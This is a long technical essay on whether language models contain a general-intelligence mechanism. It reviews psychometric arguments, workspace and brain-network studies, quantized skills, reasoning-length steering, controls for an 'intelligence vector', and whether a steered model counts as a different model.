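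Researchers could look for shared machinery within a single model by damaging it in many random ways and using each damaged copy as a row in the table of scores. If scores on unrelated tasks rose and fell together across the copies, something inside the model would be responsible. Researchers would still have to find out whether it was reasoning or a more basic ability, such as finishing a sentence.

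### Correlation without a general part

Even if models did not differ in size or training, a general factor could arise without a general mechanism. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued this in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), in reply to Charles Spearman, who had proposed general intelligence in 1904. Thomson proposed that ability consists of many small independent parts, with each test drawing on a random selection of them.

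Suppose there are N parts, and the strength of each varies independently between people with a variance of 1. One test draws on a share p of the parts and another on a share q, and a person's score is the total strength of the parts that the test uses. The variances of independent parts add up, so the scores have variances of pN and qN. They vary together only because of the parts that both tests use. If the selections are random, that is a share pq, so the covariance is pqN. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

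r = pqN / √(pN · qN) = √(pq)

With 1,000 parts and p = q = 0.5, each test uses 500 parts, and the two tests share about 250. The correlation is 250/500, or 0.5, which agrees with √(0.5 × 0.5). The tests correlate even though the model has no component for general intelligence.

The result also closely resembles what a general factor would produce. If a single factor caused all the correlations, the correlation between two tests would be the product of two numbers, one for each test. Thomson's formula has the same form, because √(pq) = √p × √q. Spearman had taken this pattern as evidence for general intelligence, but correlations alone can't distinguish his explanation from Thomson's.

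Thomson's model can also reproduce the result for language models. Suppose that each of eight benchmarks draws on a random 77% of the parts. Every correlation is then 0.77, and the first component explains (1 + 7 × 0.77)/8, or 80%, of the variation, about what Ruan and colleagues found. By chance, all eight benchmarks would share about 12% of the parts. With 41 benchmarks, as in Epoch AI's index, that share would fall to about one part in 45,000, although the correlations would be just as high.

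Some abilities in real models may be the total of many small parts. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues traced in Llama consists of hundreds of neurons that implement rough rules, none of which does the sum alone. If general ability is also built this way, a steering vector would have to improve a large share of the parts at once. A vector does affect many parts, but there is no obvious reason why the same change should help most of them.

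Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. In their model, abilities begin independently but help one another grow, as reading helps a child learn history and history gives her more to read. Each ability x has its own limit K, which depends on such things as talent and teaching. For two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.5, growth stops when

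x₁ = K₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.5x₁

If both limits are 3, both abilities end at 6. If we raise K₁ to 6 and leave K₂ at 3, the first ability ends at 10, and the second rises to 8 although its own limit is unchanged. Across a population in which K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

Something similar could happen while a language model is being trained. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned a composite skill much more easily when they also trained on the simple skills it depends on. But mutualism operates while abilities are developing, so once training ends and the weights are fixed, improving one ability with a steering vector need not improve the others.

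### What a general mechanism would have to do

These arguments show that a general factor is weak evidence for a general mechanism. They don't show that no such mechanism exists, and the only way to find one is to look inside a model. A part, direction or group of directions would have to meet three requirements:

- Unrelated tasks share it. Adding fractions, completing analogies and working out what a character in a story believes have little vocabulary in common, so a mechanism that serves all three is unlikely to be a topic or an answer format.
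- It matters for difficulty and not for fluency. Weakening it should make the model fail hard problems before easy ones, while it still writes good sentences.
- Changing it can raise performance as well as lower it. Many things can break a machine, but few can improve it.

The universal heads that Bair and colleagues found meet the first requirement and fail the second.

The requirement about difficulty needs a control, because almost any mild damage could look as if it specifically affects hard problems. Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps and an easy one takes one, and damage lowers the model's chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%. Its score on easy problems falls by 5 points, but its score on hard problems falls by 25, from 60% to 35%. A fair comparison would use random damage that lowers the easy scores by as much as the intervention being tested.

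A rise in scores can also be misleading. The vectors that made Qwen begin its answers with "To" raised its mathematics scores by getting it to start a worked solution. A part of the model would count as a general mechanism only if it raised scores beyond what good prompts can achieve, including on kinds of task that the researchers didn't use to find it.

### A workspace inside Claude

The best case for shared machinery comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026). Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and a shared workspace that makes a few pieces of information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar workspace in language models, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than the small open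 models used in most steering experiments.

They began by finding a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. At a middle layer, they calculated how a tiny change to the activation h would change the final activation at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying J by the readout matrix gives one vector per word. Moving the activation along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. At any moment only about 25 of these vectors are clearly active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activation that such a small set of vectors can express.

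The J-space contains words that the model is using but not writing. On a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activation changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

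Many different computations can use the same vector. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Country swaps were the most reliable, and number swaps did poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere.

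To find out what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to write, so that the ablation would affect its internal reasoning more than its choice of words. They then tested the model on fourteen tasks.

| Almost unchanged, even by the strongest ablation | Well below the score of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
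|---|---|
| MMLU | Reasoning in two steps |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating and summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Answering trivia questions and writing sonnets |

The ablation also lowered GSM8K scores much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written text holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This is consistent with Mack and Turner's small Qwen model, which could multiply two sums once it had written them down.

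The J-space clearly meets the requirement that unrelated tasks share it, since analogies, ciphers and translation have little else in common. It meets the difficulty requirement less well. Damage to general intelligence should have lowered the model's score on MMLU, which contains many hard questions and is one of the benchmarks behind Ruan and colleagues' general factor, but the score hardly changed.

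The form of the answer could also explain the table. The tasks on the left require the model to choose, judge or copy, while most of those on the right require it to produce something new. One could test this by asking the MMLU questions without their four options. If the score then fell sharply under ablation, the J-space would matter more for producing answers than for knowing them or working them out.

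The swaps and ablations also don't show how to make the model more capable. The "spider" vector specifies the subject of the computation, and other parts of the network produce the number of legs. Amplifying the vector would make the model focus on spiders without improving its ability to reason about them.

The capacity of the J-space may matter more to ability than its contents. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time. The model could hold two concepts at once, but struggled to solve a multi-step sum while holding an unrelated concept. In people, the brain regions that support working memory are also linked to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But it is hard to see how a steering vector could increase the J-space's capacity, because adding a concept uses some of it.

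Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who both helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, discuss what the study means for consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. Whether a workspace makes a model conscious is separate from whether it makes the model capable.

### Looking for the brain's networks

The multiple-demand network in the human brain is a closer counterpart to general intelligence. This set of regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether spatial, verbal or mathematical. It is separate from the brain's language network, and people with damage confined to the language areas can lose much of their language and still reason and do arithmetic.

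AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for both networks in language models with the tests neuroscientists use to find them in people. To find the language network, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the 1% of units (single entries of the activation after a layer) that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings.

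Setting these units to zero severely impaired the language of all ten models. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the impaired Mistral 7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the same number of random units were set to zero instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Zeroing only 0.125% of the units, chosen in the same way as the first set, also clearly lowered scores on grammar tests.

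To look for a multiple-demand network, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones. If these units formed such a network, removing them should reduce performance most on hard mathematics problems. This happened in only 3 of 10 models. The models had no more than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might still have such a network.

A follow-up study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, makes this less likely. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, five of which also processed images. Removing the units that responded most to hard sums lowered mathematics performance no more than removing random units did. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units lowered performance the most.

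Removing the hard-sum units lowered scores on three tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs more than removing units selected for that kind of reasoning did. Because mathematics and beliefs are unrelated, harm to both would suggest that the units are general reasoning machinery, but removing them harmed mathematics no more than random damage did. The units may instead do something that long stories need, such as keeping track of earlier sentences.

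*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses a more precise method and finds much clearer specialisation. It covers 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six open models have 24 to 123 billion parameters. For every task, the researchers wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave each neuron the score

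(activation on one problem − activation on the other) × sensitivity of the answer to the neuron

They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. Disabling the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%.

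Disabling the neurons for formal reasoning lowered accuracy in other domains by only 3.0%. Disabling a counterpart of the human multiple-demand network should have lowered it more, because people also use that network for difficult physical and social problems. This suggests that the models have several specialised reasoning systems and no common one.

However, the scoring method finds neurons that carry the details of a problem, so it would miss a common system that is equally active on both versions, as general machinery might be. Suppose a neuron helps the model carry out whatever calculation the problem requires, and its activation is 3 on both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The difference is 0, so its score is 0 no matter how strongly the answer depends on it.

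A better search would combine the two approaches. Researchers could look in several domains for neurons that respond more to hard problems than to easy ones, and keep only those found in every domain. Jamaa and colleagues recommend a step in this direction, since their own selection used only addition and subtraction. The researchers would then weaken these neurons and compare the effect with that of random damage that makes ordinary text equally hard for the model to predict. Finally, they would strengthen the neurons and test whether the model solved more hard problems in a domain not used in the search.

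## Whether general ability is the whole network

Nobody has yet found a part of a language model that meets all the requirements for a general mechanism. One possible explanation is that no such part exists, because general ability is simply everything the network can do. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General ability is success over many unlike tasks.
2. Those tasks draw on different knowledge and computations.
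3. Together, this knowledge and these computations take up most of the network.
4. So no single direction or small part contains general ability.

The conclusion is probably right about directions, although premise 3 is hard to defend. But the conclusion is only about what a vector can contain, and a vector might control general ability without containing it.

### A search that works for any goal

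Premise 1 depends partly on the definition of general ability. If general ability includes knowing chemistry and history, it will need a lot of the network. Many people mean something narrower by intelligence, such as working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, and that could use only a small part of the network even if storing knowledge takes much more.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) builds a proposal on this possibility. The proposal aims to make an AI pursue what people want, not to make it more capable. Wentworth assumes that training gives the AI a general-purpose search process, which finds a plan for reaching any goal it is given. He also assumes that the AI has an internal concept of a suitable goal, such as what the user intends. Researchers would find both and rewire the search process to use that concept as its goal, which Wentworth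 calls retargeting the search.

If a model had such a process, premise 2 would be only partly true, because planning a party and proving a theorem would use different knowledge but the same search. In the comments on the post, Wentworth argues that people have such a process. His example is a colleague who has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation rules for a website and ship books abroad by Christmas.

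Critics in the same discussion doubt that a general search would account for most of a model's ability. The chess program Stockfish combines a search that would work for any goal with shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win. If you wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, those shortcuts and its stored endgame solutions would be useless. Another objection is that a model can consider only a limited number of plans, so its skill depends mostly on which plans it comes up with. Wentworth replies that general methods can produce shortcuts too. In a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps wherever the start and exit are.

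Neither side offers evidence from inside a trained language model. Even if the search process exists, retargeting it would change the model's goal but not how well it searches.

### Skills as separate units

The opposite view is that a network consists of many small, separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call these skills quanta. A quantum is an indivisible module that does one thing, such as retrieving a fact or running an algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not. They wanted to explain why models improve smoothly overall as they grow, while particular abilities can appear suddenly.

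They propose that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that usefulness falls steeply down the list. The share of predictions that use the k-th quantum is

pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If every missing quantum does the same harm where it is needed, the loss that remains after learning n quanta is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 1, the first quantum matters for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A network with the first 10 quanta lacks what it needs for 5.8% of predictions, and a network with the first 20 lacks it for 3.0%.

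Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen by training small networks on 500 artificial parity tasks whose frequencies followed such a rule. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results were less clear in the Pythia language models, which had up to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several quanta. However, a skill that improved gradually would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence for indivisible units.

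In the quantization model, the number of quanta, or skill modules, a network has learned determines how good it is at everything, so test scores would show a strong general factor. Yet no part of the network corresponds to that number. Going from 1,000 quanta to 2,000 means adding 1,000 new modules, which a constant vector could not do.

Premise 2 would be true if the quantization model were exactly right, but skills may depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model typically treats skills as independent contributions and leaves their dependencies largely unexplored. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work on these dependencies, including evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

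Experiments on trained models also suggest a mixture of shared and separate parts. In the comparison of 46 tasks, those from different domains shared only 3% of their most important neurons, but analogies, ciphers and translation all relied on Claude's J-space. The argument still holds if tasks share some parts, as long as the shared parts can't do the tasks on their own.

### How much of the network the skills need

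Premise 3 follows from the quantization model if every quantum needs the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta and fills up as it learns them. But Michaud and colleagues assume that quanta are the same size without measuring it. In their model, a shortage of training data can also limit what a network learns, which could leave some of its capacity unused.

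Rankings of important neurons also can't show whether general ability uses the whole network, because researchers choose the cut-off. The comparison of 46 tasks kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, so all the tasks together could cover at most 4.6% of the neurons, however many they really use.

There is also evidence against premise 3. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that models often behave much the same overall when researchers remove entire layers. This can't be true of every layer, since removing a single early attention head from Llama-3.1-8B destroyed its ability to answer word problems. But it suggests that large parts of a network are unnecessary for most of what it does, or that other parts can replace them.

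Hendrycks and Hiscott use this finding to argue that researchers should start with representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, and leave individual neurons and circuits aside. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also cite a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task. The group did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

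Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, is unlikely to capture what today's most advanced models do, because their weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could do that, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

This reasoning supports the conclusion about steering vectors better than premise 3 does. Suppose general ability needs only 10% of a model with 8 billion parameters. That is still 800 million numbers, 200,000 times as many as in a steering vector with 4,000. So even if premise 3 is false, a direction is very unlikely to contain general ability. The claim that no small part of the network contains it is much less certain, because a tenth of the network might.

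Hendrycks and Hiscott are nevertheless optimistic about changing models through their representations. They report using such methods to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. These two positions are compatible, because changing a pattern of activity can be an effective way to influence an ability that the pattern doesn't store.

### Control without containment

A chess engine's search depth is one number that changes its strength in every kind of position. A simple engine tries each legal move, then each possible reply, and continues for a fixed number of moves, the search depth. It scores the positions it reaches, for example by adding up the values of the pieces, and chooses the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well.

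Suppose the engine's queen can take a pawn that another pawn protects. At depth 1, the engine counts only the captured pawn, worth 1 point, and takes it. At depth 2, it also counts the queen it would lose, worth 9 points, and plays a different move. Increasing the depth prevents this kind of blunder in both openings and endgames.

The engine's strength comes from its rules for generating moves, its method of scoring positions and the loop that repeats the search. The number 2 contains no knowledge of chess, and the same setting would do nothing in a program without such a loop. All four statements in the argument could therefore be true of an intelligent system that still had a single control for its overall performance.

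A language model has no adjustable search depth while computing a single token, because every token passes through the same number of layers. But it can write more tokens, and each one gives it another pass through those layers. *Learning to Ponder* (He and Tang, 2025) cites theoretical work that found feeding a transformer's output back into it effectively makes it deeper. The closest equivalent to search depth is therefore a reasoning model's token budget, the maximum number of tokens it can write before it must answer. Raising a tight budget could improve mathematics, programming and planning at once, though the budget contains none of these abilities.

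The analogy is imperfect because a simple engine always searches to its set depth, while a model may stop long before its token budget runs out. More tokens won't help a model that lacks the necessary knowledge or keeps repeating the same mistake.

A steering vector could act as a similar setting by making the model reason for longer. This would normally be elicitation, because the model already has any capability it shows when given a large reasoning budget.

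### Steering how long a model reasons

The length of a model's reasoning is easy to change. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found that five distilled reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response and five ordinary models averaged 14.4. If a model has the same chance p of stopping after every sentence, its average length is 1/p sentences, so these averages correspond to stopping chances of 3.6% and 6.9%. Under this assumption, halving the odds of stopping would explain the whole difference in length. A constant vector can easily make such a change, but the change would not make an ordinary model reason as well as a reasoning model.

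Venhoff and colleagues used three distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to make vectors for reasoning habits such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally increased the share of text that showed the habit, and subtracting it reduced that share. They did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a model that backtracks more often might be abandoning good ideas as well as bad ones.

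He and Tang measured accuracy too. They made a vector from the difference between prompts that ask for step-by-step thinking and prompts that ask for a direct answer. A controller, a small network with at most a million parameters, takes the activation as input and determines whether to add the vector. It can add the vector several times before the model generates the next token. They trained only the controller, rewarding accuracy and penalizing computation.

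Each repetition adds a smaller multiple of the vector. If the first multiple is 1 and each later one is half the one before, two repetitions add 1.5 times the vector in total, three add 1.75, and the total never reaches 2. The controller therefore sets how strongly to steer. He and Tang describe this as pondering, but repeating the addition at the same layer doesn't make the language model do any more computation.

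The table compares ordinary step-by-step prompting with the same prompting plus their method. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tokens.

| Model | GSM8K, prompt only | GSM8K, with controller | MATH500, prompt only | MATH500, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 38% (477) | 47% (305) | 26% (500) | 31% (420) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% (444) | 80% (316) | 49% (500) | 44% (426) |
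| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% (452) | 87% (308) | 51% (500) | 54% (422) |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% (282) | 73% (184) | 30% (492) | 30% (242) |

Scores on the school problems in GSM8K rose by 2 to 9 points, while answers became about a third shorter. Results on the harder MATH500 problems were mixed. Shorter answers are an odd result for a vector for step-by-step thinking, and they could have several causes other than better reasoning.

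He and Tang cut off every answer at 500 tokens. On MATH500, the Qwen models without the controller averaged exactly 500 tokens, so all their answers ran to the limit, and any unfinished solution would have counted as wrong. The controller could therefore raise the score by getting the models to the answer sooner, even if their mathematics stayed the same. Llama's improvement on GSM8K is harder to explain this way, because its answers averaged only 282 tokens without the controller.

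He and Tang also mention a rule that ends an answer when the probability of the next token falls below 0.2. They compare their method with prompting and with taking the most common of several answers, but not with a random vector or the stopping rule alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the vector's direction. The controller also changes the steering strength as it goes, so even a genuine gain would not show that one fixed setting works everywhere.

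He and Tang say that an earlier method, Fractional Reasoning, required people to tune the steering strength for each type of problem. Search depth doesn't need this tuning, since a deeper search usually helps in any position.

A constant vector can work as a strength setting if the network is trained to use it, as the chess model Maia-2 is with its rating vector. Training for reasoning might accidentally create a similar setting, much as it connected a direction in base Llama to backtracking. A vector that controls effort is therefore more plausible in reasoning models than in base models.

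### Why lowering scores is easy

Almost any disturbance can make a model worse at everything, but very few can make it better at everything. Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly, each problem has 1,000 possible answers, and added noise changes 10% of the model's answers at random. A tenth of the correct answers become wrong, which lowers the score by 8 percentage points. A tenth of the wrong answers also change, but each has only a 1 in 999 chance of becoming right, so this raises the score by only about 0.002 points.

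The score falls from 80% to about 72%, and scores in mathematics, translation or chess would fall in the same way. A vector that lowers every score may therefore be unrelated to intelligence.

One way to separate damage from a real effect is to add and subtract the same small vector. Suppose a model scores 60 unsteered, 64 with the vector added, and 52 with it subtracted. Half the difference between the steered scores is 6, which estimates the effect of the direction. Their average is 58, and the 2-point drop from the unsteered score estimates the damage from steering in either direction. A random vector would more typically give about 55 both ways, for a directional effect of zero and damage of 5.

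This calculation can mislead if the push is large or the model is already performing near its best. Karvonen's skill vector, for example, could lower the chess model's score in normal games far more than raise it.

A rise in scores is much better evidence than a fall because a rise is unlikely to happen by chance. But it can still have a trivial cause, such as answers that begin with "To" or finish before the token limit.

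### Controls for an intelligence vector

To show that a vector controls general ability, researchers would have to exclude these other explanations.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Give the unsteered model its best known prompt and a generous token budget | The vector only brings out what instructions could |
| Make the unsteered model write equally long answers, for example by adding "Wait" whenever it is about to stop | The gain comes from length |
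| Use random vectors, and vectors for related things such as careful writing, with the same length | Any push of this size would work, or the vector affects style |
| Add and subtract the vector at several small strengths | The change is general damage |
| Choose the layer and strength on separate problems | The best result was luck |
| Test unlike tasks that played no part in finding the vector, in several answer formats | The vector affects a topic or a format |
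| Use problems written after the model's training | The vector helps the model recall stored answers |

Comparing steered and unsteered models at equal output length is especially important for reasoning models. If the steered model did no better than an unsteered model that wrote as much, the vector would be controlling the model's effort. If it did better, the vector would be improving how the model uses its tokens, which is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

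Passing all of these tests would show that the vector controls the ability, but not that it contains it. Researchers could test whether it does by adding the vector to a network with the same architecture but random weights. The vector would almost certainly do nothing useful there, just as a search-depth setting does nothing in a program that has no search.

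## When a steered model counts as a different model

Suppose a vector raised a model's scores in mathematics, programming and translation, and passed every control for trivial causes. A sceptic could still object that the steered network is a different model, even if it shared nearly all its weights with the original, because changing general ability would alter so much of the computation.

Whether this is true depends on what makes two models different. There are at least three possibilities:

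- They have different parameters, so the files that store them are not identical.
- They produce different outputs from the same inputs.
- They use different mechanisms to produce their outputs.

One kind of difference can occur without the others. If we shuffle the neurons of an MLP and move each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, most entries in both weight matrices change but the outputs stay the same. Two programs can give the same products even though one multiplies and the other looks up the answers in a table. A calculator gives a different sine for 30 after it is switched from degrees to radians, but it still calculates sines the same way.

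### One changed bias

The last step in a typical layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix W, adds a bias b and puts the result into the residual stream. If we then steer by adding αv, the layer's contribution is

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side describes an unsteered layer whose bias is b + αv. If Wx = (2, 1, 4), b = (0, 1, 1) and αv = (3, 4, 0), both sides come to (5, 6, 5). Many language models have no biases, which is the same as having biases of zero. We could therefore save the steered model as an ordinary file of weights, and anyone who ran it would get the steered outputs without intervening in the activations.

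*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare steering with fine-tuning. At strength m, fine-tuning a layer changes its output by m(ΔW·x + Δb) and a low-rank adapter changes it by m·ΔW·x, both of which depend on the input x. A steering vector changes the output by m·Δb, which is the same for every input.

In a model with 8 billion parameters and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the new bias replaces

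4,096 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000005

of the parameters, or about 0.00005%. The match is exact only if we steer at every position, because a bias acts everywhere. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt, which would take a bias that switches on partway through the text.

If different parameters are enough to make a different model, the sceptic's claim is true but trivial, because it applies to every steered model, even one whose vector only makes it more polite.

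Counting the changed parameters doesn't make this standard more useful. Directional ablation also has a version that edits the weights. As *WAQS* (2026) describes it, the edit removes the chosen direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

Removing one direction from a large model's weights can change billions of entries, while steering along the same direction changes 4,096. Neither number measures how much the model's abilities have changed.

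### Fine-tuning that amounts to a vector

Some fine-tuning is effectively steering. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studies tasks in which fine-tuned models generalise surprisingly far. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to choose the risky option in made-up situations, though the options were not labelled as risky or safe. Afterwards, it could report that it was inclined to take risks. In another, it learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and could then identify the real city and answer questions about it.

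They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter at a single layer, which can add a different mixture of 64 directions for each input. They then recorded the adapter's output at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 outputs lay along the same line, so the adapter was mostly adding multiples of one vector, even on the unrelated text.

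They then trained steering vectors from scratch, which did at least as well as the adapters on the three tasks without a hidden trigger. For the city task, they added the vector only at the codename's tokens. The most natural explanation is that the vector links the codename to a concept the model already has, such as Tokyo, and the model's weights supply the facts about Tokyo.

When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same mathematical function with different random seeds, the vectors pointed in quite different directions. Two steered models could therefore have different parameters but show the same new behaviour.

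Not all fine-tuning will reduce to a constant in this way. Each of these tasks required the model to learn one fact, whether about itself, a city or a function, whereas training on a whole mathematics course would probably involve changes that depend on the problem.

### Adding and subtracting weights

There is also a kind of steering that works directly on the weights. If θ is the list of all a model's weights, researchers subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and add a multiple of the difference:

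θ′ = θ + λ(θ_tuned − θ)

Suppose fine-tuning changes one weight from 0.50 to 0.58. Adding λ times the difference to the original weight gives 0.54 when λ is 0.5. When λ is −1, it gives 0.42, which moves the weight in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. Researchers call the difference a task vector, a name they also use for an activation copied from a prompt with examples.

At λ = 1, the result is exactly the fine-tuned model, so adding the whole vector does replace the original model with a different one. A vector of this kind can carry mathematical ability because it contains everything the fine-tuning changed. The dispute about steering is interesting only because a steering vector is so much smaller. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the fine-tuning vector has 8 billion entries, about 2 million times as many as a steering vector.

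### Making a base model act as an assistant

Very small changes can transform a model's outputs. The LessWrong forum post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an attempt to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into an assistant without changing its weights. An assistant has to stop after answering a question and wait for the user, but a base model may go on to write the user's next question.

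The post's author trained vectors at all 36 layers on sample conversations, with either one or three vectors per layer. The larger version had about 276,000 parameters, 0.007% of the model's size. A language model then graded the steered model's responses to 25 tasks on instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and whether it ended its turn properly. The best vectors came close to the official assistant version of the model. Their main weakness was ending turns. Even with a good set of vectors, the model typically began to invent the user's side of the conversation after six to eight exchanges.

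This test was informal, and the author advises some caution about the scores, which did not always match the impression from using the models. But the behaviour changed a lot even though the vectors were short. Their lengths started at about 0.5 and mostly shrank in later layers, while the model's activations had lengths of 400 to 1,000 after the first five layers. Even allowing for effects that build up over 36 layers, the behaviour changed far more than the vectors' lengths would suggest.

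Being an assistant is a disposition rather than a capability, though a user who chatted with both the base and steered versions would probably say they were different models. The test did not show that the steered model knew more or reasoned better, and the author concludes that the base model already contained what it needed to act as an assistant.

Benchmark scores can exaggerate a change in the same way. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, treated as a set of biases. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems answered correctly after training on problems from the same benchmark.

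| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B goes from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them. But an answer counted as correct only if the model used mathematical markup to put a box around it. A base model that had never learned this convention would score close to zero no matter how well it calculated.

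The difference between two models' outputs is a poor guide to the difference in their abilities. At three times their normal strength, the assistant vectors tended to make Qwen write in Spanish. A model that gave the same solutions in Spanish would differ from the original in almost every word but be equally good at mathematics. Another model could repeat the original's solutions with one wrong digit in each and fail every problem.

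### The prompt objection

A change in outputs is not enough to make a steered model a different model, because a prompt can change outputs as much as a vector can. If a user asks a model to reply in Spanish or to show its working for every problem, almost all its outputs will change, but nobody says the user has made a new model.

The sceptic could accept this and reply that prompts do change the model, in effect. There is some mathematics to support the reply. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a prompt has the same effect on the output as a change to the weights. Let a be the output of a layer's attention heads at some token without the prompt, and a + d the output with it. The MLP begins by multiplying this by a matrix W. We can leave out the prompt and get the same result by changing W to W + M, provided that

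(W + M)a = W(a + d)

The smallest change that achieves this is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, suppose W leaves every vector unchanged, a = (2, 0) and d = (1, 3). Then M has the rows (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and multiplying it by a gives (1, 3), which is what the prompt contributed. M has rank 1, like the smallest adapters. With residual connections, the weight change also includes a vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector. In a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, the prompt and the changed weights produced outputs that agreed to about one part in a million.

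However, M depends on a, which differs from token to token. At a token with a = (0, 2), the matrix in the example adds nothing, and the prompt would correspond to a different M. Dherin and colleagues stress that, in general, no fixed change to the weights can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. The equivalence also holds for any prompt, including nonsense, and for an untrained network. It follows from algebra, since we can always describe a change to a matrix's input as a change to the matrix for that input, so it gives us no reason to count a prompted model as a new one.

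Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the fixed change to Gemma 3 1B that comes closest to reproducing an instruction's effect. They recorded that effect on example inputs and fitted one vector and one matrix per layer to it. The best constant vector is the average of the separate effects, which gives a justification for difference-of-means steering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

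| Task | With the instruction | With fixed weight changes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Capital of a country | 79.0 | 47.6 |
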